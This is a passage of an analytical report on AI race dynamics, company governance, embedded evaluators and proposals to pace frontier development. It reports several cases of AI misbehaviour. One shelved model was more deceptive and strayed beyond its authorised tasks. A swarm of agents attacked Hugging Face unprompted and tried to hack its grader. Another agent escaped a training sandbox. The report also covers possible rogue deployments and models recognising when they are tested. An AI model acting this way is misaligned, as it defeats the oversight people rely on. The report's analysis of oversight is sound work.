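The two researchers conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure and promote cooperation, instead of addressing only the risks to individual developers. This may be good advice, but the experiment did not test it. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so the results can't be compared with behaviour under weaker competition. The experiment provides evidence about how people respond to each other within a race, but not about whether an agreement would end one, because the players could not talk, make a binding promise, call in an inspector or agree to share the prize. The researchers discuss such mechanisms only as ideas for future experiments.

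Both players could see every past move and who was ahead, yet they still chose Unsafe more than half the time. This is a caution about research transparency, since full information about a rival was not enough to produce restraint. No version of the game hid the moves, so it is unclear whether the information helped or hurt.

Players who copy an opponent's Unsafe choice may also copy a Safe one, so an agreement that gets both sides to start carefully could become easier to keep, though it could also collapse after one violation.

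A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, as in the basic model by Han and colleagues. Each player risked only a private loss of a few pounds, so their choices are weak evidence of whether developers would hold back to protect rivals and bystanders.

### Language models in the same race

Researchers can run many more races with language models than with people. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven models play the same two-player game. The share of Unsafe moves over the first five rounds was as follows:

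| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

A model can come close to the human average and still be a poor substitute for people. Pham and colleagues grouped similar sequences of play and found eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into one of just two. The model played Unsafe in almost every decision when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, a far sharper switch than any in the human data.

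It is also uncertain whether the models understood the race. The researchers tested this by scoring 685 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. It recalled the rules correctly 97.4% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it updated the state of the race correctly in only 22.2% of answers and calculated the expected payoff correctly in 16.7%. If a model cannot work out who is ahead, its moves are not based on the danger of falling behind, even if they look reasonable.

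Qwen was not among the seven models in the comparison, and larger or newer models may well do better, so its results do not show that the seven misunderstood the game. But Pham and colleagues report no equivalent test for those seven, so the models' moves cannot yet count as informed strategy.

Researchers who simulate a race with language models can also make the models play cautiously or recklessly by rewriting a sentence of the instructions. With identical rules but different background stories, Qwen's share of Unsafe moves ranged from 0% to about 33%. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised a model's share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points. In contrast, people's measured attitude to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

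Pham and colleagues also tested GPT-5-nano in races with three, four and five players, where it chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time. Adding players changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions too, so the effect of competition alone is unknown, and the results don't properly test the prediction by Armstrong and colleagues that more teams usually mean less safety.

### Treaties, spies and dice

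Companies and governments can lobby, spy, merge, sign treaties and go to war, none of which a choice between two buttons captures. Players can try all of these in Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game that researchers developed in Cambridge and Oxford. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

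Four teams usually play the United States, China and two large technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. A turn covers about two years. Each team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind and decides which AI research to pursue, openly or in secret. All teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice. The most advanced technology in the game is AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a final dice roll determines whether it is safe.

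Company teams seldom held back on their own. When all research was public, they almost always ended up in a race. They spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was but often neglected it in their own research. No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, even though the facilitator explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Ignorance probably doesn't explain this, since at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

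Governments usually initiated cooperation with companies, by nationalising them or forming partnerships with them. Cooperation was easier on the Chinese side, where government and company players often planned their moves together without being told to. American companies tended to want something in return, such as favourable regulation, and were more likely to act without their government's knowledge.

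Only a few games produced an agreement to slow development or pursue it jointly. The facilitator could then secretly ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was easier if the parties had put little effort into verification, and teams rarely prioritised audits of AI companies. Deception was common outside treaties too, and in most games teams publicly condemned underhand behaviour while engaging in it.

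In quite a few games, the runner-up also attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that a good outcome often requires rival states to guarantee each other's autonomy before either has the technology. In the Armstrong model's terms, such a guarantee would lower enmity, because losing the race would no longer mean subordination. They could not say what would make the winner honour the guarantee.

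The games that ended well usually involved coordination between states, and often a pause before AGI that left time to check its safety. The chances of a good ending were best when years of trust-building were followed by a treaty with strict verification, but even then the result usually depended on dice rolls.

These findings rest on the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They describe most results as happening "often" or "usually", without giving a count.

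Some of the patterns also follow from the rules. The designers made companies outpace governments unless governments acted early, so the slowness of government in the game partly reflects their own assumption. The refusal to delay deployment is more striking because teams had a free choice, but several teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, when a player who waits may never get another chance. The analysis also leaves out games played with a "policy tree", a 2023 addition that reflects newer research on how to govern frontier AI. It therefore provides little evidence about how players behave when they have a well-developed set of policies to choose from.

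Players generally portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about safety as the American one. But most players came from Europe and North America, so this is evidence of how they imagine the Chinese government and isn't reliable evidence about Chinese officials.

### Crisis meetings after AGI

RAND's Day After AGI exercises are shorter and more tightly scripted. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes two-hour sessions in which 10 to 16 people with relevant careers work through a crisis that unfolds in two turns. In the reported runs, participants played members of the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security. A facilitator acted as National Security Advisor, and the group recommended a course of action.

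Girven, who works on the project, counted 52 exercises with nine scenarios when RAND published its first report in October 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has since run hundreds.

The first report, *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of a scenario named Two Moonshots. Participants first learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company said it had already reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

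Participants often recommended more investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies. They also looked for ways to give the companies sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country with AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Others worried more about safety and were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

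Participants faced the same events but had different beliefs about what kind of contest they were in. This fits Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument that the case for racing depends heavily on whether AGI brings a decisive advantage. Participants wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether it does, and to check a company's claim that it had reached AGI.

The scenario also presented a Chinese race to AGI as a fact, although this is disputed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is determined to race to superintelligence. Participants might have made different recommendations if the intelligence had been ambiguous, so we cannot infer from the runs how officials would respond to the present situation.

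Smith and colleagues report four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency, which begins with a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in the story, investigators trace the attack to uncontrolled AI agents that are spreading through computer networks worldwide.

Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A government that guesses wrong might retaliate against a country facing the same attack. Participants therefore gave high priority to finding the source quickly. They also wanted secure communications, backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan for shutting down infected machines. Many doubted that anything would work once the agents had spread so widely. Some of the expertise they wanted is mostly in private companies, so the government might have to rely on AI developers to help judge whose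 AI was responsible.

All the participants in these two scenarios played the American side. They could recommend an understanding with China, but there was no Chinese team to accept it, refuse it or cheat on it. RAND has also used this format with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, as described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). They too played members of a single government, this time confronting criminals who misused a frontier model.

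### What role-play can establish

Smith and colleagues use games because AGI does not yet exist and nobody knows which factors would matter most in a crisis. Role-play is good for finding gaps in a plan. If experienced people cannot choose a response until they know who attacked them, a government has reason to work on identifying attackers now, however likely the attack is. A game with opposing teams can also reveal moves that a planner missed. A written plan, such as AI 2040's Plan A, relies on assumptions about how every party will respond, whereas in a game other players decide.

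Role-play is weak evidence of how often something will happen. Treaties failed in most of the few Intelligence Rising games that had them, but this doesn't show how often real treaties would fail. The failure rate in the games depends on the scenario, the facilitator and which people chose to take part. Many players already worked on AI risk, and some games took place at effective altruism conferences, where concern about AI is high.

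Players also have little at stake. This might make them more reckless than real leaders, who would have to live with a war or a disaster. It might equally make them more cooperative, because they don't lose votes or company shares when they make a concession to China.

None of these studies compared groups that had an institution with groups that did not, so we can't tell from them whether an institution restrains a race. Researchers could test this by letting half the pairs in the Fernández Domingos and Han experiment make binding promises, or by giving half the Intelligence Rising groups an inspectorate that detects most cheating.

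## Can a company's own structure restrain it?

In the models and games above, each company acts as a single player. But a real company has directors who can dismiss its chief executive, investors who supply its money and staff who can leave. Some AI developers have deliberately used these divisions by giving certain people the power to put a public purpose ahead of profit.

### Three legal forms

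In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Nonprofit control puts a charity in the shareholders' place. The charity's directors usually choose their own successors. Investors can buy a claim on the profits without getting a vote on who runs the company. They then cannot formally reverse the board's decisions, but they can refuse to put in more money. State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court if the directors abandon the charity's purpose.

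A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose founding documents name a public benefit. Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, requires a PBC's directors to balance this benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of others the company affects. The directors decide how much weight each gets. Shareholders elect the directors unless the company arranges otherwise, and only shareholders can sue over the balance. The board and a majority of the voting shares can together delete the public benefit from the documents. Elon Musk's xAI started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada but had dropped that status by May 2024, a change CNBC reported more than a year later.

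Anthropic is a PBC with a further check, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect some of the directors, at first one out of five and later a majority. They choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. The Trust put Jay Kreps, a software executive, on the board in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. A majority chosen by the Trust could overrule the founders and even dismiss Dario Amodei. But a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this a failsafe for an experimental structure. Its 2023 announcement of the Trust did not give the size of the supermajority, which outsiders would need to know to judge how secure the trustees are.

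Selling shares to the public would affect these checks. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic planned to list this year, at an expected valuation of more than $2 trillion. Shareholders of a private Delaware PBC need 2% of its shares to sue over the balance between profit and public benefit, which would be $40 billion of stock at that valuation. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. Far more people could therefore bring a case, though Delaware courts rarely overturn an informed decision by directors who have no personal interest in it. A listing also spreads shares among more owners, which is the attraction of Nick Bostrom's open global investment model. Wider ownership would make it harder to assemble a supermajority against the Trust, unless a few holders kept most of the votes.

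### OpenAI's charter and its board

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its 2018 Charter said that its primary duty was to humanity. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be that the project had a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years.

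In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, such a promise would amount to very low enmity, because a developer willing to help the winner has little reason to cut precautions. But the Charter left the details to case-by-case agreements and let nobody outside OpenAI decide when the condition applied. A company can nearly always find a reason to think that a rival is not careful enough or not yet close to building AGI. OpenAI has never announced that a rival qualified, although by late 2026 Anthropic's models were roughly level with its own.

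Computing power cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit OpenAI created a company that outsiders could invest in. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company. The company advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

On 17 November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave the public few details. Within three days Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, had offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who wanted to follow. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around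 $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

OpenAI's directors had a clear legal right to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make the staff work for a successor or stop Microsoft from hiring them. Microsoft had no vote on the board, but its ability to hire the staff gave it influence. If the directors had held firm, they might have kept control of a company with few researchers, while its former staff built the same technology at Microsoft without a nonprofit overseeing them.

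Poor execution may also explain the outcome. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without warning important partners. Better preparation might have kept more of the staff on their side. Yet a board that needs the support of employees with valuable shares is not an independent check on the pursuit of profit. The directors also lacked information. One of them, Helen Toner, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

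### After the recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, it said the nonprofit would keep control. It completed a revised restructuring in October, which removed the caps on profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new PBC, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The Foundation appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them, so the investors who hold about three-quarters of the shares do not choose the board.

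The attorneys general also obtained conditions. The PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide on safety and security, and the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model. These terms are stronger than Delaware's ordinary balancing rule. But when the new structure began, nearly the same people, including Altman, sat on the boards of the Foundation and the PBC, so the Foundation's directors would mostly have to overrule themselves to overrule the company. The pressures of 2023 have also grown, because OpenAI needs much more capital than it did then and its staff own more valuable shares.

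OpenAI gave some evidence of restraint in the autumn of 2026, when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, Reuters, September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

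OpenAI's decision to shelve the release was costly for a company with close competitors, so its safety tests are more than a formality. But the decision shows only that executives can hold back a model when they agree with their testers, not what would happen if they disagreed. A company can also still use a shelved model internally, where it may help to build the next one.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, October 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests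 before safety. Korbak recalled being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public evidence does not settle who is right. A company has to protect its secrets, and a researcher can break a reasonable rule with good intentions. But OpenAI both wrote the rules and decided that the three had broken them. Whichever account is correct, other employees who are unsure what they may tell outside evaluators have reason to be more cautious, and those evaluators depend heavily on what employees are willing to tell them.

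### Evaluators inside the building

Outside testers used to examine a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testers can't learn about these from the finished model. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

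This argument became urgent in the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) recounts that the agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei responded by committing Anthropic to embedded evaluators, the first step in a three-step plan to slow AI development. On 12 September, Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would also have "employee-like access".

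METR had already tried a weaker arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but couldn't make them very hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could have non-public details about themselves removed, and could withdraw without anyone outside knowing. METR admitted that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgement, including how hard it resisted redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions.

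Anthropic's older agreements gave the company still more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the three METR reviewers kept all their conclusions, but when a company has a veto, readers see only the reviews it allows.

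Anthropic published the new terms on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), adds that Anthropic gave up its veto. The company can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

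OpenAI announced its own programme a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a defined task. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that it will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms meant to keep them under control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a review of how well OpenAI's internal alignment tests detect deception and manipulation. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

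The published terms differ considerably.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, continuing | Six people, four months | A team that OpenAI approves, six weeks |
| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessors | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
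| What the company can remove | Material in narrow categories agreed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can say about removals | Whether they were justified | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

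OpenAI is especially cautious about conversations between its employees and Apollo's team. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The public could therefore learn that OpenAI would not confirm an employee's warning without learning what the warning was.

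In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

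The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because outsiders have no other evidence about those models. Transluce's terms partly make up for this, since the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the unredacted report and Transluce can take disputes over access directly to the committee. The board of 2023 had no such source. An evaluator may be more useful for informing a board that can halt a release than for publishing heavily edited reports.

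### Does embedding work?

METR's first results from Anthropic came out on 5 November. Anthropic made heavy redactions, but METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss. So readers know roughly what is missing, though they have to trust METR's judgement of what it means.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the danger that AI would speed up AI research. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. An evaluator beholden to the company would have had strong reason to leave this out, especially when the company was about to sell shares. According to NPR, METR's work at Anthropic prompted calls for new regulation of recursive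 self-improvement.

Sceptics doubt that such independence can last. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, predicted that embedded evaluators would either depend on the company for high salaries or earn a fraction of what its staff earn and eventually apply for jobs there. He compared the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's compliant auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Anthropic's terms, published after he wrote, answer part of the objection. Anthropic does not pay METR, and IT之家 reports that METR takes no donations from AI companies or their employees. Evaluators could still be attracted by better-paid jobs at the company. OpenAI's protocols include cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest, which may help.

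Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR's personal ties to AI companies would probably disqualify it as an auditor under the rules for accountants. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social connections with employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. But the field is so small that few people have the necessary skill and no such ties, so stricter rules might leave nobody able to do the work.

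Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can take back whatever authority METR has, is harder to answer. Anthropic likens its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but as Karpf says, banks admit examiners because the government requires it. American bank regulators can demand records, fine a bank, order it to stop a practice and remove its executives. METR can only ask for information, publish its findings or leave.

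METR's one advantage over bank examiners is that it can tell the public when a company has crossed a danger line, whereas their reports are normally confidential. Examiners have legal power, but that doesn't guarantee success either. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in 2023 found that its supervisors had seen some of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough. An effective system would probably combine the examiners' power to compel with METR's right to publish, but no AI evaluator has both.

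### What state law adds

American states have started to make some of these promises compulsory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write their own safety frameworks, publish and follow them, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, though it might not cover a dispute like the one at OpenAI. It protects employees who assess or manage critical risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Private evaluators such as METR are not on this list, so an employee can have less legal protection when talking to one than when contacting the attorney general.

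New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), the act applies to frontier developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million and gives them 72 hours to report a critical incident. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, at most 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. This would hardly deter a company that expected to gain from being first. The reporting requirement may matter more, because an incident that becomes public can drive away customers and invite lawsuits.

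Illinois has gone further on inspection. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The requirement removes the weakness Gyges identified, because a developer will no longer be able to avoid outside review by withdrawing permission.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science of measuring AI risk lags behind the discussion of auditing. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control, and training may just have taught models to do well on the existing tests. An auditor can check whether a company tested its model, reported the results and followed its framework. But until better methods exist, even an auditor with full access and legal backing will have to rely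 largely on judgement to decide whether the framework is strict enough.

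## Can rival companies agree to slow down?

When a company with strong internal checks spends weeks on safety, its competitors can use that time to catch up. In 2026 people at the leading American developers began to ask for a way to slow down together. They call this pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping.

### Who has promised what

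*Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement with 1,171 signatories, asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the option to slow down if more time is needed, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, but the statement contains no promise by any company. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools before the government gets involved.

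Amodei called for a slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had seen little point in one in 2023, because models then were too weak to show researchers how a dangerous model might behave. Current models give them plenty to study. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

The first step of Amodei's three-step plan is Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, which is the only part that binds anyone. Amodei wants governments to require the same of Anthropic's competitors. The second step asks frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Amodei warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult and would need government support. The third step, coordination with authoritarian states,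 is a job for governments. Amodei called the evaluators the key to verifying any commitment on pace, but none of the three steps commits Anthropic to a particular pace.

According to Karpf, Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably, and Altman made the same promise on evaluators. Amodei thinks companies would need an antitrust waiver before they could coordinate their pace. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Altman did not want OpenAI to wait for the government to grant one. Neither the favourable responses nor Altman's unwillingness to wait commits a company to slowing down.

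Anthropic made its first measurable commitments on 30 November, when Amodei published a second essay. The company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general abilities from a vast amount of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

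Amodei's second essay also proposes a new route to a general slowdown, through a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development as a whole. Companies would not need to trust each other to keep an agreement, because the government would enforce the same rules on all of them.

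### OpenAI's limit on superiority over people

A few hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want frontier companies to agree on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before crossing each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards.

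Amodei mainly wants time to make AI systems reliable, whereas OpenAI's limit would also apply to systems that are already reliable. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). On this view, solving alignment would not be enough to justify a company building an arbitrarily capable system.

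OpenAI proposes to measure progress mainly by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. The tester gives the model a text one word (or part of a word) at a time and records the probability p that the model gave to each word that came next. Perplexity is exp(−average of ln p). If the model gives every correct word a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10, as if it were choosing at random among ten words. With a probability of 1/2 for every correct word, its perplexity is 2.

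Perplexity is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but it has weaknesses as a legal or contractual limit. Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed it, accepts that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. A company could stay within a perplexity limit while making its models far more capable through longer reasoning or better tools. Faisal points out that OpenAI calculated its published scores on its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. Language models also already predict text better than people do, so a regulator cannot use a perplexity score to judge how far a model is ahead of people at running a company or designing a weapon.

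OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still keep track of what a model is doing. But as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, it has not said where that threshold lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI believes society must decide how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but does not say whether a legislature, a regulator or something like a citizens' assembly would decide.

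Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier company should be willing to make this commitment. Until someone sets a threshold for what counts as surrendering control, nobody can tell whether OpenAI has broken its word. The promise to stop competing in its 2018 Charter had the same flaw, because OpenAI alone judged when it applied. OpenAI's conduct in September is better evidence that it is willing to slow down. After an AI agent escaped from an isolated training environment, the company paused the training and testing of its most capable models, a pause it says came "at a real competitive cost".

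### How much time do the delays buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 6% of the delay's length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the group's model underestimates the effect, but only slightly.

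The estimate assumes that Anthropic delays one training run but continues its research. Its staff and AI systems can keep testing ideas during the delay, so training can begin in January with better methods than they had in November. This recovers much of the lost time.

A waiting period works differently because it slows the loop in which each model helps to build the next. Amodei suggests that a law could initially bar companies from using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones for 60 to 90 days, and could let a government agency extend this substantially. Lifland gives these median delays:

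| Waiting period for each new model | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay but has several times the effect, because it recurs with every generation. The figures in the table rest on generous assumptions. For the longer period, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, whereas Amodei would apply it only to significantly more capable models. The 14-day figure depends on Anthropic continuing its experiment throughout the rapid acceleration. Lifland also stresses that the medians come from wide ranges of possible outcomes.

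Even the most favourable of these figures, five months, is less than half the shortest delay that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. Most of the delay would therefore have to come from other parts of his proposed law, or the agency would have to extend the waiting period substantially.

Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay looks better when judged by its stated purpose. A passage quoted by StanislavKrym says Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Six weeks might be enough to close known security gaps, even if the delay doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities. Amodei also calls the delay "very substantial" in so close a race, but the sacrifice was probably smaller than that suggests. If research continued in the meantime, which would explain why the delay gives society so little extra time, Anthropic may have lost six weeks of sales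 from a new model but much less of its technical lead.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks it will take researchers many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence. Since the American lead over China is much shorter, he concludes that a slowdown confined to American companies cannot make the risk very small. Amodei would have the government block the training or use of a model that crosses a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. Lifland supports giving the government this power but prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Regulators could apply a cap without agreeing on how dangerous a particular model is, which nobody can yet measure well. But they would have to distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers, and companies would have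 a strong incentive to obscure the difference.

### Why American law treats a joint pause as suspect

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices or restrict output, are illegal per se, which means that courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them.

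A joint pause takes the form of an agreement by competitors not to develop or sell something, so a court might treat it as a restriction of output. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) examines this problem using a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. In the scheme, testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and other developers pause work on similar models. They all resume once the danger has been dealt with and the models meet agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how the companies commit to pausing.

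| Form of the pause | What links the companies | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself under public pressure | No agreement | Low |
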